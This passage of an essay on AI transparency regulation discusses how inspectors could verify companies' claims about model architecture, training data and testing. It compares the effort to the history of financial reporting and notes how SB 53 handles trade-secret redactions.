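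Architecture is the easiest of McGraw's three items to check. A model's weight files show the number and size of its layers, and the code that runs it shows whether it loops. An inspector could run the declared version on a few hundred prompts and compare its answers with the public product's. But the architecture reveals fairly little about behaviour. Two models with the same architecture can have very different weights, and one may refuse to help with a cyberattack while the other complies.

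Training data is a better guide to what a model might have learned, but it is harder to verify. A company could leave a dataset off its list, and nobody could reliably detect the omission by examining the weights. Inspectors would need purchase records and training logs. They could also rerun a short stretch of training from a saved copy of the model, using the declared data, to see whether the weights came out nearly the same. They could check the tests by repeating a random sample and comparing the results.

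All of this requires people with access to the company's systems. That is awkward for McGraw, who dismisses evaluators working inside AI companies and compares them to cult members asked to report on their own cult. Government examiners would answer part of his objection.

Financial reporting developed in a similar way. Harvard's Ash Center notes that the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first provide for standardised reports or cover banks and railroads. Accountants, auditors and rating agencies later gained a stake in making the system work, and Congress strengthened it after successive crises. AI companies could also begin with incomplete reports, although new generations of models arrive much faster than accounting standards developed.

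Trade secrets will be a constant source of conflict. SB 53 lets a developer remove them from its published documents if it describes and justifies the removal as far as it can and keeps the full version for five years. Readers of the published document cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped a competitor or embarrassed the company, though an examiner with the full version could.
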